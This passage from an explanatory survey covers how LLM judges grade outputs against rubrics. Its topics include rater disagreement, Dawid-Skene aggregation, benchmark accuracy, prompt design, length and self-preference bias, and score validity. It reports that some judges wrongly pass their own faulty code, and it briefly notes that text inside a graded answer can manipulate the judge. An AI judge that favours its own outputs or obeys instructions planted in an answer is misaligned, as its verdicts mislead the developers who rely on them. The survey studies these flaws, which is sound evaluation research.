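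### Noise, vague criteria or legitimate differences

If disagreement is noise, the remedy is to average more raters. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k raters, each with reliability r, is

reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of .58, and the average of all 17 had a reliability of .96, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. By the same formula, the average of two professors' grades would have a reliability of .73, and the average of three would have .81, so the first few extra graders raise reliability the most.

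A later German study had 15 or 16 correctors grade each of 15 mock-exam scripts on a scale from 0 to 18. The correctors had a model solution but no point scheme. On average, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart. That gap grows with the number of correctors. If the grades are roughly normally distributed, two correctors chosen at random would differ by about 2 points, which is still enough to change the result for a candidate near the pass mark.

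Averaging makes a label reliable without making it valid. In Narayanan's study, the average ratings from both SummEval panels, experts and crowdworkers, were reliable, at about 0.8 for coherence. The largest LLM judge's scores correlated at 0.43–0.61 with the experts' but only 0.03–0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the judge's did. The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which article a summary came from and hardly at all on which system wrote it, so hiring more crowdworkers would have made the averages more precise without making them more useful.

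A second view is that the criterion causes the disagreement. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) and 13 language models sorted texts from 14 political science studies into yes/no categories. The models disagreed with each other far more on texts that had divided the three researchers, which suggests that the texts or the instructions were the problem. For one task, the researchers then rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, and their agreement (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They had written the new rules themselves and were classifying the same texts again, which probably helped. But several models that had done neither also came to agree more with the researchers, so the clearer wording seems to have helped too.

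Some ambiguity remains however the rubric is rewritten, so Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range instead of forcing a label on each ambiguous reply. Suppose 60 of 1,000 replies clearly break a rule and another 100 are ambiguous. The violation rate is then between 6%, if none of the ambiguous replies count as violations, and 16%, if all of them do. This range reflects the ambiguity but may be too wide to support a decision.

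A third view is that both verdicts can be right. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that raters who consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable usually have to pick one. If these raters tend to pick "no" and a judge tends to pick "yes", they appear to disagree although they read the reply the same way. The researchers recommend asking raters for every verdict they consider reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

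A study of Thai bar exams, described in Nagl's survey, supports both the second and third views. Agreement among three examiners had an alpha of .36 overall and .75 where the grading regulation was explicit. Where the regulation did not address an issue, 22 of 26 LLM judges gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading. None reproduced the minority examiner's reading, although it was defensible. A majority vote would have recorded that examiner as wrong.

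Evaluators can often find out why raters disagree. If raters change their own verdicts when they review the same output again, their ratings were noisy. If the disagreement disappears when someone rewords the criterion, the original wording was the problem. If informed raters keep their opposing verdicts and give good reasons, averaging their ratings will not produce a correct answer.

### Majority vote, Dawid-Skene and soft labels

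Majority vote counts all raters equally, which works well if they are similarly accurate. The Dawid-Skene model, from 1979, instead estimates how accurate each rater is, even when nobody knows the true labels. It gives each rater a sensitivity and a specificity, and alternates between two steps:

1. Using the current estimates of the raters' error rates, calculate the probability that each output truly meets the criterion.
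2. Using those probabilities, re-estimate each rater's error rates and the base rate.

The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing. Raters who often side with the probable truth gain weight.

Suppose three physicians judge whether replies make clear that a parent must take a baby to a doctor that day. Half of the replies do. Dr Adams is right 95% of the time, her two colleagues are each right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. On one reply, Adams says yes and both colleagues say no. The odds that the reply meets the criterion are

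(0.95 ÷ 0.05) × (0.30 ÷ 0.70) × (0.30 ÷ 0.70) = 3.5 to 1

The Dawid-Skene label is yes, with a probability of 78%, while the majority label is no. A soft label records the raters' split, so the reply is one-third yes. An evaluator can then give a judge partial credit based on the share of raters who agree with it.

Among 100 such replies, the physicians would typically be unanimous on 47. Adams and one colleague would outvote the other on 42, and the two colleagues would outvote Adams on 11. Say an LLM judge matches 45 of the unanimous verdicts and sides with the majority on 34 of the 42. On the last 11, it sides with Adams 8 times. Its measured accuracy depends on how the evaluator treats the splits:

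| Treatment of splits | Judge's measured accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keep only unanimous replies | 96% |
| Majority vote | 82% |
| Dawid-Skene | 87% |
| Soft labels, with partial credit | 75% |
| Accept any verdict a physician gave | 98% |

The judge's verdicts are the same in every row. Leaving out replies with split verdicts removes the hardest ones, and accepting any physician's verdict counts the judge as correct when it makes the same mistake as a physician. The soft-label figure looks low partly because a judge that always sided with the majority would get only 82%. Dawid-Skene labels are the most accurate in this example because the majority is right only 89% of the time, while Adams is right 95% of the time.

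Dawid-Skene assumes that raters' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, and it does worse when they aren't. If Adams's colleagues had trained together and shared a mistaken habit, their agreement could lead the model to overestimate their accuracy and underestimate Adams's. *AGORA* (2026), which proposes a newer model for combining LLM judges, warns that any method that learns only from the raters inherits the biases they share. It also finds that Dawid-Skene needs several times as many items to reach the same accuracy.

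Two raters are too few for the basic model. With yes/no verdicts, it has five unknowns (the base rate and two error rates per rater), but two raters produce only three independent frequencies. Three raters produce seven frequencies for seven unknowns. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applied the model to just two LLM classifiers and used 400 human labels to set its starting values. Soft labels don't require the model, but with two raters they can only be 0, ½ or 1, which is a crude estimate of how a profession would divide.

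### Is a judge that matches human agreement as good as a human?

An LLM judge can be less accurate than every human rater and still agree with people at least as well as they agree with each other, which evaluators often cite as support for a judge. Suppose three human raters are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Two of them agree on 82% of outputs, and their majority is right on 97%. A judge that is right only 85% of the time agrees with that majority on 83%, so it appears to be more accurate than the humans. It agrees with each individual rater on only 78%.

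Published comparisons make the mistake of comparing a grader's agreement with consensus labels to the agreement between individual raters. In a legal research benchmark that Nagl reviews, LLM judges had a kappa of .71 to .73 with the majority of three attorneys, compared with .64 between individual attorneys. Hisada and colleagues report that all nine of their graders exceeded the 0.756 agreement between two physicians, with balanced F1 scores of 0.795 to 0.851. But they scored the graders against adjudicated labels. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of verdicts, and the final label on each disputed verdict must match one of them. The physicians therefore matched the final labels about 88% of the time on average, which is probably better than the best grader. Comparing the physicians with the final labels favours them, however, because their own verdicts helped to make those labels.

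HealthBench's figures come from a fairer test, which scores both the grader and each physician against individual physicians' verdicts. OpenAI reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, about the level at which physicians agree with each other. Two re-runs in 2026, by Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, and in *MeditronFO* (2026), gave the models a small lead. Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, found a large gap in the other direction on their own medical cases:

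| Source | Data | Grader | Grader with physicians | Physicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnoli and colleagues | 3,000 HealthBench examples | GPT-4.1 | 0.707 | 0.681 |
| *MeditronFO* | All 29,511 HealthBench cases | Gemma-4-31B | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| Yan and colleagues | 292 criteria from 50 cases | GPT-4.1 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

GPT-4.1 scored higher on the third set than on HealthBench, but it fell well short of the physicians on the third set because they agreed with each other much more than those on HealthBench did. A model can match human agreement more easily when that agreement is low. Agreement between physicians also varies within a benchmark. On ClinConsensus, Zheng and colleagues found macro-F1 between two groups of physicians ranged from 0.706 to 0.837, depending on which model had written the answers.

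Borgohain and Mariathas argue that physicians' disagreement mechanically caps the score a grader can reach, so a macro-F1 of 0.709 should not count as a fault in the model. The cap depends on how the 22.5% disagreement rate is spread across cases. If about 87% of physicians would take the same side on every case, a grader that always took the majority side would agree with individual physicians 87% of the time, even though physicians agree with each other only 77.5% of the time. If physicians divide evenly on 45% of cases and agree on the rest, no grader can exceed 77.5% agreement. With HealthBench's pass rate of 77%, the best possible macro-F1 would be about 0.78 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. Both are above 0.709, so disagreement explains much of the shortfall from a perfect score but probably not all of it.

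Even in a fair test, a physician and a judge can agree with other raters equally often but make errors that differ in how much harm they cause. The physician may make scattered mistakes that a colleague would catch, while the judge may overlook the same dangerous drug in every reply.

For their clinical benchmark, Zhao and colleagues had three senior physicians grade the same replies without seeing each other's verdicts or the automated grader's. They scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth deciding where those two disagreed, so no physician helped to set the standard for their own score. However, their pass rule for the automated grader was lenient. It could pass if its 95% confidence interval included the physicians' average, and a smaller test set would have made that easier by widening the interval.

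## How LLM judges apply a rubric and where they err

An LLM judge works only from text, so the evaluator has to put the output and the criteria into a prompt and then turn the model's reply into a verdict. The design of the prompt and the number of calls to the model can change that verdict, but some errors persist whatever the evaluator chooses.

### From prompt to verdict

Answer A tells the parent to bring the feverish baby to a doctor and also suggests ibuprofen. To check the criterion "recommends ibuprofen", the evaluator's software builds a prompt for the judge with the parent's question, the answer, the criterion and instructions for deciding whether the answer meets it. Because the answer is in the same prompt as the instructions, text in the answer can manipulate the judge.

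How a judge should decide borderline cases depends on its instructions. The prompt in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) counts a criterion with several parts as met only if the answer meets all of them. The prompt that Peng and colleagues used for research reports accepts a paraphrase but not partial coverage. For answer A, the correct verdict is "met", although the answer loses 8 points as a result. A judge that confuses "met" with "good" will get criteria that deduct points wrong.

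A program then extracts the verdict. In the research prompt, the judge must begin its reply with "yes" or "no" and then give a short justification. The justification comes too late to change the verdict, although models that reason before replying may already have considered the evidence. In Peng and colleagues' prompt for coding agents, the explanation comes before the verdict.

Some of a judge's replies do not follow the required format. Peng and colleagues replaced unreadable verdicts with random ones, which pulls a judge's measured accuracy towards 50%. Dropping them can distort the results too, because some questions may lose more answers than others. In Zhu's test on science answers, all 30 unusable replies came from three of the 15 questions, and two of those questions lost all 14 of their answers. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026)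 recommend checking for missing, off-scale and constant scores before comparing judges.

The evaluator can send one criterion per call or the whole rubric as a batch. Sending one criterion per call costs more because the judge has to process the same output each time. With 11 criteria, the HealthBench median, three judges that each vote five times would need 165 such calls to grade one reply. In a batch, each verdict should include its criterion's identifier. If the software matches verdicts by position and the judge skips the third criterion, the software assigns every later verdict to the wrong criterion.

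### Accuracy on research reports and coding logs

In June 2026, Peng and colleagues published RuVerBench, which tests how well judges decide whether an output meets one criterion. It has 2,458 output-criterion pairs, 1,615 from research reports and 843 from the logs of coding agents. The reports average about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), and the logs about 49,400. Two groups of people independently labelled every pair and agreed on 90.4%. The researchers rechecked the evidence to settle the rest.

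They tested 18 models. These are some of the results, in balanced accuracy, averaged over four categories of criteria in each domain:

| Grader | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Hired annotators | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| Internal annotators | 93.6% | 86.2% |
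| Average of the two human groups | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judge in each domain came close to the human average, but on coding logs that average combines two groups of people with very different results. GPT-5.4 did better than the internal annotators but more than five points worse than the hired ones, whom the researchers had selected for accuracy in a pilot. As in the Japanese HealthBench study, the comparison also favours the people whose verdicts went into the reference labels.

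Small score differences on coding logs mean little, because only 145 of the 843 pairs are failures. If the failures are spread evenly over the four categories, each one a judge misses lowers its score by about 0.35 points, so the 1.1-point gap between GPT-5.4 and the human average amounts to about three verdicts.

Nine models scored above 90% when judging research reports, but none did on coding logs. Logs are longer, and the evidence for one criterion may be scattered through failed attempts, repairs and tool outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored 87.8% on planning criteria but 72.1% on tool-use criteria, so a judge with a good overall score may still be unreliable on parts of a rubric.

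Peng and colleagues read the leading models' errors and found two main kinds. A judge might accept partial evidence, for example by counting "see a doctor if she gets worse" as meeting a criterion that requires advising a visit that day. Or it might add a requirement that the criterion does not contain, for example by rejecting "take her to a doctor today" because the reply gives no reason. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding logs, often enforcing conditions that did not apply, but more lenient on research reports. Claude Opus 4.7 was lenient on the logs and strict on the reports. Developers therefore cannot assume that a judge will be as strict in one domain as it is in another.

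### Batching, voting and prompt wording

Peng and colleagues also tested different judging procedures with six models on a fifth of RuVerBench. Batching several criteria into one call had small and mixed effects on research reports. On coding logs, every model lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. Batching requires the judge to find separate evidence for each criterion in the same long log, so judging one criterion per call is safer for coding logs.

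In tests, running the same judge repeatedly with some randomness and taking the majority vote helped a little on reports and more on logs. Most of the gain came from the first three to five votes.

They also added one of two instructions to the standard prompt. The flexible version accepts equivalent wording, and the strict version requires explicit and complete satisfaction. The table gives the change in balanced accuracy, in points, with the strongest judge of coding logs at the top:

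| Judge | Reports, flexible | Reports, strict | Logs, flexible | Logs, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to prompt wording, but the table supports this only in part. The two weakest models gained the most from the strict prompt, yet Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, lost 9.2 points with it. The exact changes are also uncertain because the sample is small. If it has the same proportions as the full set, it contains about 29 failed coding pairs, and each additional one a judge misses lowers its score by about 1.7 points. Neither wording was reliably better, so a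 developer has to test a prompt on labelled outputs from the domain where the judge will be used.

### One plain rubric or many small questions?

In their RAND report, Dev and colleagues compared five ways of getting a numeric score from a judge:

- **Single rubric:** one call with the complete rubric and scoring scale.
- **List of items:** a separate call for each required item, with the results added up.
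- **Decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- **Rewritten rubric:** a model makes the rubric more detailed and structured (the report calls this metaprompting).
- **Optimised prompt:** software adjusts the instructions to reduce errors on artificial examples.

The four benchmarks were school essays, replies to harmful requests from HarmBench, answers to biology questions, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. For GPT-4.1 as judge, the average error, as a fraction of the scoring scale, was:

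| Method | Essays | HarmBench | Biology | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Rewritten rubric | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| Optimised prompt | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best, or within 0.003 of the best, on every benchmark. The report's headline result compares this method with baseline graders, which were weaker models that also used a single rubric. The 9 to 25 percentage point drop in errors therefore measures the benefit of a better model. The evidence about methods comes from comparisons that keep the model the same, like those in the table.

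Some of the elaborate methods may have failed because of one bad prompt. On HarmBench, four of the five judge models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437 with the rewritten rubric. Errors this close suggest that the models gave almost every reply the same score. Dev and colleagues suspect that the optimised prompts fitted the artificial examples too closely.

These results are compatible with the case for atomic criteria because they concern a different question. The biology rubrics listed between 1 and 22 required items for each question, so the criteria were specific whether the researchers used one call or many. Splitting the grading across calls reduced error for the three smaller models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. The errors of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o rose slightly. Most of these differences were within the margin of error.

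The reference label for each essay was a single overall mark from 1 to 6. An expert can weigh an essay's strengths and faults together in a way that no weighted sum reproduces, even if every verdict in the sum is correct. In HealthBench, by contrast, physicians label each criterion, so a judge that answers the criteria separately does the same task they did. The decomposed rubrics also had the weaknesses of model-written criteria, and the researchers set their weights using only 85 artificial examples. The judges were older models that did not reason before answering, so newer ones might handle the methods differently.

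A checklist of questions may not be enough on its own to produce reliable scores. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, tested scoring methods on four sets of texts with four judge models. In 9 of the 16 combinations of texts and model, a plain checklist agreed with human scores better than a single overall judgment did. Their method, RULERS, was the best of five in 14. It fixes the checklist before grading starts, requires the judge to cite evidence from the text, and uses 200 human-scored examples to convert the results to the human scale.

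The other methods did not have those examples at first. When Hong and colleagues gave them the same conversion, with GPT-4o mini as judge, agreement on argumentative essays was 0.54 for overall scoring, 0.55 for the plain checklist and 0.71 for RULERS, measured by a form of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. On summaries, the figures were much closer, at 0.37, 0.39 and 0.40. Part of RULERS's advantage on essays may come from the conversion, which used several separate scores in RULERS but only a final score in the other methods.

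### Length

Length is a commonly suspected source of bias, because a longer answer can look more thorough without being better.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had three LLM judges and 151 people rate replies from 25 models. When averaged by model, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, and the human ratings at 0.44. The judges seem to have relied on length, while people may have considered whether the extra words were needed.

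However, the human averages were noisy, with a reliability of 0.31, and noise lowers a correlation. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability:

0.44 ÷ √0.31 = 0.79

Much of the gap between 0.87 and 0.44 may therefore be noise. The effect of length also depends on the criterion. The same judges' ratings of responsiveness, a broad quality close to helpfulness, correlated with length and formatting at 0.16 at most. A strong link between length and verbosity ratings therefore does not show that judges reward long answers in general.

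### Self-preference

The clearest evidence that models favour their own outputs comes from criteria that a program can check. If a model's code fails a software test, for example, a judge that says it passed is wrong. Pombal and colleagues measured how often each judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs, and divided this by how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

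On coding problems, the ratio was 20.15 for GPT-5, 5.97 for GPT-OSS-120B and 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It was 1.03 for Gemma 3 27B and 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B, so not every judge favoured its own outputs. GPT-5's ratio is so high partly because it rarely passed other models' faulty code. Overall, 97% of its verdicts were correct, but even an accurate judge can give a misleading comparison if most of its errors are passes for its own faulty outputs.

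A strong model's mistakes might simply be harder for any judge to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how difficult all 12 judges found it to grade. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and was zero in the easiest group.

On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own replies about 4.6 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than its general strictness would predict. Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. The Llama models showed no strong self-preference. These figures are less certain than those for code because the reference was a majority vote of five LLM judges, not human labels. Self-preference was especially likely on criteria that describe faults and on those about communication and emergency referrals.

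A model can favour its own work without recognising it. If it misunderstood a problem while writing code, it may misunderstand it in the same way while judging that code. Pombal and colleagues found that judges better at identifying their own outputs tended to favour them more, so recognition may also contribute.

Hiding model names does little to stop LLM judges from favouring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions, and each ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the names removed only about 8% of this bias. Seven of the eight judges still showed the bias when they had no rubric, so the rubric was not its source.

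Pombal and colleagues found much less self-preference in rubric grading than in pairwise comparison, where the judge sees its own answer next to a competitor's. A developer comparing models should still avoid using one of those models, or a closely related one, as the only judge.

### Criterion order and wording

When a judge scores several criteria in one call, their order can affect the scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested this on stories and news summaries by changing the order of the criteria. A criterion's position had a statistically significant effect on its score in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, though this count does not measure the size of the effect. Grading one criterion per call avoids the problem, but Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges graded criteria separately than when they graded them together.

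Rewording or reordering a rubric can change an LLM judge's results even if the intended meaning stays the same. When Hong and colleagues reversed the order of their rubrics and paraphrased them, results generally changed more for methods that worked directly from the rubric text than for RULERS, which had fixed its checklist in advance.

### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues reported in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) that the text of a criterion partly predicts the judge's verdict. They had Qwen2.5-7B judge HealthBench replies by four other models, then trained classifiers to predict its verdicts from the criteria alone. The classifiers had a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88% on criteria held back from training, and also beat chance on the criteria of ResearchRubrics.

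This result alone does not show that the judge ignored the replies. A perfect judge's verdicts would also be partly predictable from the criteria, because few replies recommend a dangerous drug and many tell the user to see a doctor. The researchers accept that differences in difficulty could explain the result, and ran two further experiments to test whether the judge responds to changes.

In one experiment, the criterion stayed the same and the reply changed. Another model wrote one reply that was meant to meet the criterion and one that was meant to violate it. The outcomes for 493 pairs were:

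| Judge's verdicts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both correct | 186 (37.7%) |
| "Met" for both replies | 107 (21.7%) |
| "Not met" for both replies | 112 (22.7%) |
| Both wrong | 88 (17.8%) |

A judge that tossed a coin would get both verdicts right on 25% of pairs. These counts give the judge a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 60%, only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. Although the researchers inspected the replies, some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

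In the other experiment, the reply stayed the same and a model reversed the criterion. The verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of replies by Gemma and 32.2% of those by Llama. Bagaria and colleagues count the rest as failures, but in most of those cases the judge answered "not met" both times, which can be correct. For example, a reply that only explains how to take a baby's temperature meets neither "advises a visit today" nor "advises against a visit today". Giving the same verdict twice is clearly wrong only if the new criterion is the exact negation of the old one.

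The researchers say that limited model capacity does not explain their findings, but they tested only one small judge. On RuVerBench, Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size, also performed close to chance on research reports, while much larger models scored above 90%. The results are a good reason to distrust unchecked small judges, but they are weak evidence about the strongest ones. Developers can test their own judge the same way by editing a few replies so that the correct verdict changes.

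### Why repeatability is not accuracy

DeShong and colleagues cite a study of two small LLM judges whose scores were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with those of human raters. Agreement between repeated runs of one prompt measures only how much the model's replies vary at random. Zhu points out that testing whether verdicts depend on the prompt's wording requires varying the wording, and testing whether they are correct requires reference labels.

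Voting makes a judge more repeatable by reinforcing the verdict it already tends to give. Suppose a judge votes five times on one output and the votes are independent:

| Chance that one vote is wrong | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1% |
| 30% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 84% |
| 95% | 99.9% |

Voting improves accuracy on outputs that the judge usually grades correctly, but lowers it on outputs that the judge usually gets wrong. If a judge consistently misreads the same sentences, as Zhu's judge may have done when it credited outputs with elements they lacked, more votes will not correct the error. This may be why the gains from voting on RuVerBench levelled off so quickly.

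### Why panels help less than their size suggests

A panel of different models can correct mistakes that only one of them makes. Suppose each judge is wrong on 10% of outputs. The benefit of a majority vote depends on how many of those errors the judges share:

| Number of judges | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, half of errors shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
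| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% |

When judges share errors, increasing the panel from three to nine lowers the error rate by less than one percentage point, because all nine still misjudge the same 5% of outputs.

Different LLM judges share some of their errors, but not all. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs, which they call surprisingly low. Low overlap is a good reason to combine these models, but their errors are not independent. If overlap means the errors two judges share as a proportion of all the errors either one makes, two independent judges that each get 8% of verdicts wrong would overlap by about 4%, roughly a quarter of the figure for research reports.

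Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges from different model families on simple writing instructions. The majority vote was at least as accurate as each member, and it reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Including accurate judges helped more than including many families, so adding a weak model for variety may achieve little.

Judges on a panel can also agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) show in *CARE* that averaging the judges' scores or taking a majority vote may then help little, or even amplify the error. Their method uses the pattern of scores across judges to separate quality from influences such as length or style. In tests on 12 benchmarks, it reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with other ways of combining judges' scores.

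One version of the method assumes that quality is the strongest influence the judges share. If length influences them all more strongly, this version could measure length instead of quality. The researchers suggest using a small set of human-rated examples when that assumption is doubtful.

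## Whether rubric scores track quality

A grader can get every verdict right and still produce a misleading score, as happened when answers A and B to the parent of the feverish baby tied. Whether a score reflects quality depends on the criteria, the formula and the decision the score is used to make.

### Validity as an argument

Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, two theorists of educational testing, shaped the view that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test itself. Nagl applies this view to law exams: a score is valid for a use when evidence supports each inference from the answer to the decision. Suppose a hospital plans to offer parents any chatbot with an average rubric score of at least 0.8. Its argument has four links:

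| Link | What the hospital assumes | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to verdicts | The grader applies each criterion correctly | Error rates against reference labels |
| Verdicts to score | The formula weighs merits and faults as a doctor would | Doctors' overall judgments of replies with different patterns of verdicts |
| Score to quality | The criteria cover good advice and little else | Checks of coverage and of whether distinct qualities get distinct scores |
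| Quality to decision | Chatbots above 0.8 serve parents well | An outside criterion, such as whether sick babies reach a doctor in time |

Strong evidence for one link cannot make up for a missing one. The hospital could check coverage by asking doctors who have not seen the rubric to list what a good reply must do, then looking for anything on their lists that the rubric omits. It could check that the rubric separates accuracy from clarity by rewriting a reply in plainer words without changing the advice. The clarity score should then rise while the accuracy score stays the same.

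Evidence that rubric scores track quality also has to fit how the scores will be used. In an example from Nagl, a grader marks every script three points too high, so the marks correlate perfectly with the correct ones. The error doesn't affect the ranking, but it lets candidates pass who should fail.

### What agreement with people leaves untested

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before testing most of this chain. Early studies relied mainly on convergent validity, the degree to which a measure correlates with another measure of the same thing. They usually compared the judges' scores with human ratings, which may not be valid either.

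Their main example is SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries. Its human raters saw five summaries together and scored each from 1 to 5 for fluency, which their instructions defined as how well written and grammatical the individual sentences are. Later studies compared LLM judges with those ratings but gave the judges different tasks. One used its own definition of fluency and a scale from 1 to 3. Another gave no definition and asked for a score from 1 to 10 or a choice between two summaries. If such a judge's scores correlate with the human ratings, the judge and the raters may be assessing grammar in the same way, or they may only share a general impression of the summary.

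Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that LLM judges often confuse fluency with relevance. This confusion would keep scores from tracking quality even if total scores matched human totals.

This criticism applies less to HealthBench, where physicians and judges answer the same yes/no questions. But their agreement supports only the first link. Even if a judge and a physician always agree on whether a reply mentions feeding the baby, that isn't evidence that mentioning it should earn 3 points.

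An LLM judge can also agree with people on average scores without agreeing on individual outputs. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) had five models interpret remarks from interviews with teachers. The judge's average scores for each model broadly followed the same trends as human ratings. But its faithfulness and correctness scores for individual remarks often differed from the human ratings when the speaker's meaning was subtle or not literal. People rated only 12 interpretations per model, so even the averages are rough. The researchers recommend using such scores to screen out weak models, which requires less evidence than trusting a particular interpretation.

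### A direct test with lawyers

Testing whether a score tracks quality requires a standard of quality independent of the scoring method. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) created one by generating outputs meant to differ in quality. It used 30 tasks, 16 on transactions and 14 on litigation, from a private test set belonging to the legal AI company Harvey. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 50 outputs at each of three intended levels. The prompt asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions, including precision, completeness and nuance, with all six set to the same level.

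The 51 lawyers who judged the outputs had a median of 10 years' experience. Each lawyer alternated between two methods from task to task. On one task, they scored an output from each level with Harvey's rubric. On the next, they compared three such outputs in pairs, with no ties allowed. The study collected 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments, or about 17 lawyers per task for each method.

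| Measure | Rubric | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Single judgments that favour the higher level | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

Comparison was more accurate than rubric scoring on both measures, but by very different margins. For the first row, Yang and colleagues pooled all the lawyers' judgments on a task, then compared the resulting order of the three levels with the intended one. The second row shows the accuracy of single judgments, with half credit when two rubric scores tie.

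Pooling judgments turns a modest advantage into a large one. If 17 lawyers independently favour the higher level 66.9% of the time, their majority is right 93% of the time. If they favour it 54.2% of the time, their majority is right 64% of the time. The real results were similar, with the pooled comparisons putting 91% of the pairs of levels in the intended order and the pooled rubric scores 57%. The correlation widens the gap further because, with three levels and no ties, it can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping two neighbouring levels in a correct ranking therefore lowers it from 1 to 0.5.

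The 0.908 figure is therefore relevant to a benchmark that pools many lawyers' judgments. A firm where one partner chooses between two drafts should expect the choice to match the intended order closer to 66.9% of the time, with about one choice in three going against it. Adding more lawyers would not necessarily make the rubric scores match the intended order, because the average scores would converge on the order the criteria favour, which may be different.

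Scores on individual criteria help explain why the rubrics did so badly. When the researchers compared outputs from different levels on the same criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. The higher-level output earned more points in 13–14% of them and fewer in 10–12%. Harvey explained the purpose of 84 criteria from five of the rubrics, and 67 of those criteria matched one of the six dimensions in the prompt, mostly completeness. Such a rubric has few ways to reward depth or nuance, which the prompt also varied.

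### How far the intended order measures quality

The levels came from one model following one kind of prompt, and asking for "excellent" work does not guarantee it. GPT-5.4's rubric scores give reason to doubt that the "excellent" outputs were better. From the lowest level to the highest, the average points it awarded rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but its average deductions for faults such as invented or irrelevant material rose from 1.9 to 3.0, so the total fell slightly. If these deductions were justified, the "excellent" outputs had more faults as well as more merits, and should not have scored higher. But deductions mattered little in the lawyers' own scores, so they cannot explain most of the human result.

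Real work is also more mixed in quality. An associate's memo may be thorough but unclear, or brief but precise. Yang and colleagues tested mixed profiles with GPT-5.4 as judge and found a similar advantage for comparison, which favoured the higher level in 58% of judgments, against 45% for rubric scores. No lawyers took part in that test, and Claude Opus 4.6 had again written all the texts. Most evaluations compare models, and the differences between two models may be quite unlike those between two prompts.

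Length is a more serious complication, because the output intended to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. To test the effect of length, the researchers kept the excellent outputs and had the model rewrite the weaker ones to be longer. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 comparisons. They had preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of these comparisons before the rewrite, and preferred it in 43.7% afterward.

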